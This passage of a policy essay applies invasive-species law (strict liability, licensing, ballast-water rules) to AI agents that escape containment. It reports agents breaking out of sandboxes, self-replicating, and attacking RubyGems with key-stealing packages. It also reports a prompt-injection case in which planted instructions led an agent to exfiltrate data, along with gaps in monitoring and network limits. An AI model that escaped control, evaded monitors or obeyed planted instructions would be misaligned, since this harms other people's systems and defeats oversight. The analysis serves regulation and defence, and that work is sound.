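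They propose regulating early and collecting money in advance to cover harm and recapture. They would license the inventor, the design, the manufacturer and the owner, and would tag each machine. Dangerous types would be subject to strict liability, as wild animals are, while milder ones might get something like the "one-bite rule" that some American states apply to dogs. Each machine could carry a bond or an insurance policy to pay for harm. Part of the licence fee could go into escrow to reward whoever captured the machine if its owner lost control of it. Florida pays python hunters an hourly wage, plus at least $50 for each snake over four feet long and $200 for an active nest, but it never collected money for this from the people who imported the snakes.

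Stone and Stone write about physical robots, and some of their measures would work badly for software. Unlike a stolen taxi, an agent can copy itself and leave its tag behind, and a bond large enough for one instance would not cover a thousand. A bounty on software would also invite fraud, since a hunter could make copies to turn in.

The test for abandonment transfers better to AI agents. A regulator would tell the owner to give the machine an instruction, and would treat the machine as abandoned if it did not carry out the instruction within a set time. This is a practical check on whether an accountable party can still direct an agent. It would identify a forgotten agent on a rented server, but an owner could pass the test with the original while a copy ran uncontrolled elsewhere.

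The article also casts doubt on the idea that licensing applies only to release. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's scheme, a python that its owner dumps counts as an escape. Florida requires permits both to release foreign animals and to possess dangerous ones. A law that licensed only deliberate release would not have covered the pet trade, from which Florida's pythons probably came.

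### Strict liability for escapes

The common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, does not limit liability to releases either. Its best-known rule of strict liability concerns escapes. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn had said that someone who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk.

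Similarly, if a tiger gets out and mauls somebody, the victim doesn't have to prove that the cage was badly made to hold the keeper liable. The American *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, has distinguished between native animals, for which the keeper's liability ends once they return to their natural state, and foreign ones, for which it continues. AI agents have no native range, so by this logic their keepers would stay liable.

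English judges have sometimes confined the *Rylands* rule to escapes. In a 1985 case, police fired a gas canister into a gunsmith's shop to drive out an intruder, and the shop burned down. The judge thought that *Rylands* did not cover something the police had sent out deliberately, and held them liable for negligence instead. On this view, the strictest form of liability does not apply to deliberate release, the pathway that supposedly calls for liability.

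Strict liability is useful after an escape because it removes the victim's main difficulty, which is proving fault. The neighbour of a reservoir or a laboratory can usually tell where the harm came from but can't see what went wrong inside, and the keeper holds the records. After a release, the publisher's act is often public and undisputed, and the victim struggles instead to trace the harm to that publication and collect damages. Strict liability doesn't make either of these easier. A laboratory that loses control of hundreds of coordinated agents is also likely to be a large company that can pay damages, since running that many agents takes a lot of computing power. Liability therefore seems better suited to escapes from large laboratories than to open releases.

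The existing rules would still need adapting. Courts have narrowed *Rylands*, and Australia's highest court absorbed it into ordinary negligence in 1994. The rule was made for things that leave someone's land and damage property, while OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's own machines and sent commands to somebody else's. Much of the harm in such cases is the cost of investigation and interrupted business. In the 1960s, an English court considered what would follow if a virus had escaped from a research institute, infected nearby cattle and forced local markets to close. Auctioneers who had lost business could not recover their losses, because the virus had damaged nothing they owned.

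American courts apply a broader rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. These activities are uncommon and remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. Testing hackers' tools on thousands of highly persistent agents might qualify. A developer could argue that good containment makes such tests safe, but then any escape would look like negligence. If it argued instead that no containment is good enough, it would be describing an abnormally dangerous activity.

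### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI escaped, and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's law against unfair competition and its law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. Neither law is specific to AI.

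Bonta alleges fault rather than asking the court to impose strict liability, which would hold OpenAI liable regardless of fault. He alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If OpenAI did refuse, victims of an escape would have reason to want strict liability, because even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting the records that would show fault.

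*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other laboratories did report incidents in 2026, though most of those involved a connection that was already open. OpenAI also cites its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether they amount to a nuisance.

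The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer whom the company misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, but his request for a court order changing how the company works would probably have the greatest effect. A judge who granted it would be setting conditions for future tests, much as a regulator does in a permit, but would be doing so after the escape had already happened.

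### Similar laws for different pathways

Hulme and colleagues thought that three of the six pathways (releases, escapes and contaminants) merited similar legislation. All three begin with trade in a commodity, so a government can act on an importer or exporter before anything gets loose.

Existing permit and liability rules mostly cover both release and escape. Florida requires licenses both to keep dangerous animals and to release foreign ones. The EU requires consent for the riskiest contained work, and its environmental liability rules cover both pathways. Relying too much on the distinction would also cause practical problems, because the same weights may be in a closed test in March, on a thief's drive in April and on a public website in May. A law that covered only one of these situations would leave the developer free to neglect the other two.

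But laws with a similar structure can still require different assessments. Before a release, the regulator needs to know what the organism or model will do once it is everywhere, because there will be no barrier. A regulator assessing a contained test needs to know whether the barrier will hold, and could reasonably allow work on a model that would be far too dangerous to publish. The two European directives handle both cases with the same basic tools, assessment and consent. An AI law could do the same, with one authority, one register of developers and separate criteria for releases and tests.

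Licensing works less well for contaminants, because nobody applies for permission to carry something they don't know about. A nursery that exports maples knows it is exporting maples, so an inspector can ask it to check for beetles, but the maintainer of a software package may have no idea that it contains an agent's files. The rules therefore have to cover how publishers and platforms handle everything that passes through them.

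## Containment and vector rules as controls on accidental spread

Rules on accidental spread can require the people who keep agents to build better barriers, and the people who run the carriers to filter what passes through. Both kinds of rule are already used against invasive species. Fur farms have to maintain fences, and ships have to treat their ballast water regardless of what is living in it.

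According to Hulme and colleagues, a government can regulate escapes if it knows where people keep the species, sets and enforces the conditions of keeping, and can trace an escaped animal to its owner. Governments know roughly where the large AI laboratories run their models. But the laboratories have mostly written their own containment rules, and in one case in 2026, outsiders took four months to trace a group of agents to its probable owner.

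### Known premises

Few companies can train the most capable models, and large data centres are hard to hide, so a regulator could list the main sites fairly easily. But the list would not show which agents were running there. Even OpenAI missed one version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack when it first shut them down. A useful register would therefore list each environment in which an agent can act, including those run by contractors such as Irregular, and record the model, its tools and its network connections.

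Deployers are much harder to list. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and ordinary users to secure the systems they control. On that view, a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on an old laptop is a keeper too. Regulators already inspect banks and could check their agents, but no government is going to inspect every laptop. Exotic pet laws address this problem by requiring permits only for dangerous animals. An AI law could require registration only for agents that have hacking tools or can rent their own machines, although someone running an open model at home could ignore it with little risk of getting caught.

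### Conditions that OpenAI set for itself

Right after the attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the new requirements. Any code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, and network controls should block internet access even if an agent breaks into one machine or service. OpenAI also began removing vulnerable shared services. In pathway terms, this closes corridors like the package service that its agents had used to find one another.

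OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to slower AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also lists encryption and protection of the weights for Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities. These measures would help against theft as well as escape.

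In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training and testing environment that the company's strongest models had tried to break. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. An inspector checking the environment against a written specification would probably have missed some of these flaws. A good standard would therefore require such attacks as well as a list of barriers.

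OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the other measures. OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are unbreakable, and if a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and the output of frontier research models also stops if that system fails. Each model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

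The review before employees get a model may matter most, because that is when the company deliberately loosens containment. Employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems, since an agent without either would be of little use to them. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the UK AI Security Institute's incidents as cases where an agent could do more than its operators had authorised, which a stronger sandbox would not have prevented. Conditions of keeping for a deployed agent need to cover which accounts it can use and what it may do with them.

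### The time it takes to notice

According to OpenAI's figures, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause under the August procedure, while the November switch takes 35 seconds. In Palisade's trials, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself to a new machine, so an hour might be long enough for one copy to escape. The automatic pause removes the wait for a human decision, but only for breaches the system recognises.

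In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published, Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. OpenAI's experience in the summer supports this, because its agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert led the company to them.

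The September incident is more encouraging, since OpenAI's monitors caught the research model that had gained internet access. But it is also evidence against the barriers. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that one compromised machine or service would not open a way to the internet, and a month later a configuration error opened one. The design may be sound, since the company was still introducing those controls.

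Better monitoring would also do little about agents that have already left. OpenAI can watch a model's internal activity because the model runs on its machines, but a copy on someone else's server would be visible only through its effects, such as strange traffic or an unexpected bill.

### Who could enforce the conditions

No government has yet set a containment standard for AI as specific as the EU's contained-use directive for dangerous microbes, which requires particular barriers for each class of risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) maps the company's practices to California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework. The European code includes models that copy themselves out among the insider threats developers should guard against. Signing the code is voluntary, although the AI Act's underlying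 duty to secure the riskiest models is binding. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a maximum time for stopping an agent or a minimum number of barriers.

The American government was at an earlier stage. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was still collecting comments on how to secure agents, including *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026).

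OpenAI has asked for stricter rules than it currently faces. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that every frontier training run based on reinforcement learning should need structured safety documentation before it continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. In its policy plan, OpenAI promises to build common standards as "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), its later proposal for shared checks doesn't specify when a check would apply or how a developer would pass it, which would leave an inspector with nothing to enforce.

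Self-written rules also depend on the company's willingness to follow them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If a court agreed and ordered changes, the order would bind OpenAI but no other company.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will search hard for holes. She wants standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat on tests, and rules that bind every company equally.

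She identifies a real difference between agents and farmed animals such as mink, which don't get cleverer every six months. OpenAI tests barriers with its strongest models, which partly answers her argument because the tests improve along with the agents. But the testers have to find nearly every hole, because an agent could escape through any one they miss. Her case for uniform rules seems even stronger. Containment takes time and computing power, so a company that skips it can move ahead of one that doesn't, while any harm falls largely on other people.

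### Tracing an agent to its owner

In May 2026, agents flooded RubyGems, the main public registry for Ruby software, with packages that nobody had asked for. In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced the uploads to OpenAI's internal agents, using only the public packages, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Some of the packages tried to steal users' keys through a flaw that RubyGems had not yet discovered. Others made RubyDoc.info, which automatically builds documentation for new packages, run code the agents had chosen.

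Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, links the attack to OpenAI partly because many packages had "oai" in their names, author fields or fake email addresses. He was more persuaded by the files they fetched, which resembled those that another group of agents had collected through disused wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

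These clues were accidental. A farm animal's ear tag identifies its owner because the law requires the tag and the animal can't remove it, but nothing obliged these agents to leave a name. Kitts and colleagues also report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. A regulator would need a different remedy for each: better records for a company that can't recognise its own agents, and a duty to report, with a penalty, for one that stays silent.

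### Rules for the ship, whatever the species

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004, and it came into force in 2017. Each ship carries a plan for handling ballast, a record of when it takes on and discharges water, and a certificate. Most ships also need a treatment system, typically a filter followed by ultraviolet light or a disinfectant. An inspector can check these without knowing which species are in the tanks. The shipowner is responsible for complying, despite not intending to carry the organisms or knowing what they are.

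The limits for discharged water depend mainly on the size of the organisms in it. A cubic metre must contain fewer than 10 viable organisms of 50 micrometres or more, roughly the width of a fine human hair. For organisms between 10 and 50 micrometres, the limit is fewer than 10 per millilitre. The only organisms the Convention limits by name are a few microbes that indicate a danger to human health, such as the cholera bacterium.

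A ship that meets these limits can still legally discharge almost 100,000 of the larger organisms and almost 100 billion of the smaller ones in 10,000 cubic metres of water. If, for illustration, each of 100,000 larger organisms had an independent one-in-a-million chance of founding a population, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10% for one discharge and 63% after ten. With 100 times as many organisms in untreated water, a single discharge would make success almost certain. So the standard can greatly reduce propagule pressure, but a busy port may still be invaded.

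The best evidence that such rules work comes from the North American Great Lakes, where regulators used an older and simpler method. From 1993 the United States required ships arriving with full ballast tanks to exchange the water at sea. New species kept appearing, partly because most ships arrived loaded with cargo and officially carried no ballast. Their tanks still held residual water and mud. When the ships took on lake water as ballast, it mixed with this residue, and the ships later discharged the mixture. Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008 by requiring ships to flush those tanks with salt water.

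The ecologists Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac reported in 2022 that the rate at which new alien species established themselves had then fallen by 85%, to its lowest level in two centuries. They compared the historical record before and after the rules, but had no similar lakes without rules as a control. Some recent arrivals may also be undiscovered, which would make the fall look larger than it was. Still, the rules probably caused much of the fall, because salt water kills many freshwater animals and ballast had been the main source of new species. A saltwater port might benefit less from flushing.

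### The wrong part of the ship

A ship can also carry species on its hull. In a survey of ships visiting German North Sea ports in the 1990s, the biologist Stephan Gollasch found non-native species in 96% of hull samples but only 38% of ballast water samples. Governments had been concentrating on ballast, and the international rules on ballast are binding while the guidelines on hulls are still voluntary. Since 2018, New Zealand has required arriving ships to have clean hulls.

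These are the percentages of samples that contained at least one non-native species, so they do not show that hulls cause more invasions. Hull scrapings and nets of ballast water also differ in material and quantity, and a small water sample can easily miss a species that is rare in a large tank. But the survey suggests that a rule could work perfectly on ballast and still leave a major route open.

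Nobody has done a comparable survey for AI agents. In the incidents of 2026, agents reached outside systems through packages, open internet connections, flaws in shared services, and login details that were guessed or exposed. A government that regulated only package registries could miss the other routes, just as one that inspected only ballast tanks could miss species that arrive by other means.

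Software has no equivalent of the size limit either. A technician can count organisms under a microscope, but the same small text file may be documentation on one machine and an agent's memory on another. Treatment has a closer equivalent in software than counting does. The tainted Cline update added OpenClaw through an install script, a short program that runs automatically when somebody installs a package. Package managers that refuse to run such scripts without approval, as some now do by default, would have blocked OpenClaw even if nobody had recognised it.

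### Four controls on digital carriers

Carriers of AI agents include rented machines, software packages, accounts and network connections. Each suggests a control that somebody other than the agent could apply:

| Control | Who bears the duty | What it would catch | Main cost | Does it catch agents built on open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Companies that rent out machines or host models | An agent that buys computing power with no accountable customer behind it | Identity checks and lost privacy for every customer | Yes, if they rent; no, if they run on private or stolen machines |
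| Registry screening | Package registries | Scaffolds, install scripts and mass uploads | Delays and false alarms, often at registries with little money | Yes, because the registry checks the package |
| Agent identification | Deployers, and the websites that check | Stray agents whose owners followed the rules | Less anonymity online | Only if the owner leaves the identifier in place |
| Limits on outbound connections | Whoever runs the agent's environment | Escapes, and infected agents that call out | Less useful agents | Only if the keeper applies the limits |

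#### Customer checks

Several governments and researchers have considered requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies with foreign customers. These checks would restrict access to a resource that agents may struggle to get, since Palisade expected suitable processors to be the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. They would apply equally to an escaped agent and one launched deliberately.

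Rules that require checks only on foreign customers, or on those who rent enough processors to train a large model, would miss an agent that rented one machine through a domestic account. An agent that calls a hosted model needs no special processor and could run on the cheapest server available. But it depends on its account with the model's host, so both server providers and model hosts would have to check their customers.

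Stolen accounts are the main gap in identity checks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told the US standards agency that an agent with legitimate access gets past a network's outer defences because everything it does is authorised. An agent using a verified customer's password would pass an identity check for the same reason. To detect it, the cloud company would have to notice a change in the account's activity, which means monitoring honest customers too. Some small open models can run on a good personal computer without any identity check.

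#### Registry screening

RubyGems' experience gives some idea of the burden screening would impose. Estimates of the flood's size range from hundreds of packages on 11 May, in the account by Kitts and colleagues, to more than 2,000 by 12 May, in The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026). The agents had bypassed email confirmation and created accounts in bulk. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems closed new registrations from 12 to 16 May and that administrators removed more than 500 packages. The freeze slowed the flood but also prevented all legitimate new users from registering for four days.

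A delay would be less disruptive than a freeze. If package managers refused any version less than a day old, automated scanners would have time to examine it first. This would have protected ordinary users from the tainted Cline update, which was available for about eight hours, and from the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 left on PyPI for about an hour. Some package managers already offer such a setting. But urgent security fixes would also arrive a day late, so a registry would need a way to exempt them, and attackers would try to exploit that exemption.

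Screening works on packages regardless of which model wrote them, so it is one of the few controls here that cover open models without their owners' cooperation. It would be less likely to spot a memory file that a developer had packaged by mistake, because ordinary notes look harmless. It also covers only the public registries, so it would miss an agent that copies itself directly to another machine, as Palisade's agents did.

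It is hard to decide who should pay for the checks, because registries distribute free software and everyone who uses it benefits. Large technology companies depend on these registries and could fund the checks. AI developers could also owe a registry compensation for trouble their agents cause, provided somebody can trace the agents to them.

#### Agent identification

An agent could use a digital signature to let websites identify the company or person responsible for it. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025 so that sites can verify where they come from. A signature is hard to forge without the key, but an agent that obtains the key could use it. If the agents on RubyGems had signed their uploads, the registry could have contacted OpenAI the same day.

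But anyone who runs an open model with a public scaffold can easily remove the signing code, and an escaped agent might remove it itself. Microchips for pets have the same limitation. They return lost dogs to owners who registered them but don't identify smugglers. Signing would still be useful when an agent escapes from a careful company, and it would also provide the owner's address for the test of abandonment that Stone and Stone propose for machines.

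Websites could put more pressure on unsigned agents by refusing to serve them. But a site would have to tell unsigned agents from people, and agents can imitate people well enough that the site might end up asking everyone to prove who they are. That would harm dissidents, whistleblowers, and people without official documents. It seems more reasonable for sites to require identification only for actions that can do damage in bulk, such as publishing packages or opening many accounts.

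#### Limits on outbound connections

A keeper can limit what leaves an agent's environment, usually with a list of approved destinations. These limits act before the agent reaches anyone else's machine. They resemble the ballast rules in that they don't depend on what the agent is or what its goals are. They also take little effort compared with searching for a lost agent. They would not contain an agent that a hobbyist launches with no operator, since the hobbyist would not set them.

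Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites does not reliably stop data from leaving. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* describes a case from Anthropic in which an attacker planted a file containing instructions and a hidden access key in an agent's workspace. The agent followed the instructions and used the attacker's key to upload data to an approved site, even though the sandbox worked as intended. SecurityInfoWatch recommends limiting which functions of a site an agent may use, as well as which sites it may contact.

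Some of the RubyGems packages showed a related weakness by making RubyDoc.info's machines collect public documents from British government websites, so the agents could get material from one site through another. An operator who approved a documentation site as harmless might not realise that it would also fetch pages on request. Operators have to judge each approved site by everything it can do, and a busy agent may need hundreds.

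A simpler control is to limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had set such a limit on the systems that hold the weights of its most capable models. At a hypothetical 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to transfer, long enough for even slow monitoring to detect it. The same limit would barely delay the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, since 50 kilobytes would transfer in 0.04 seconds.
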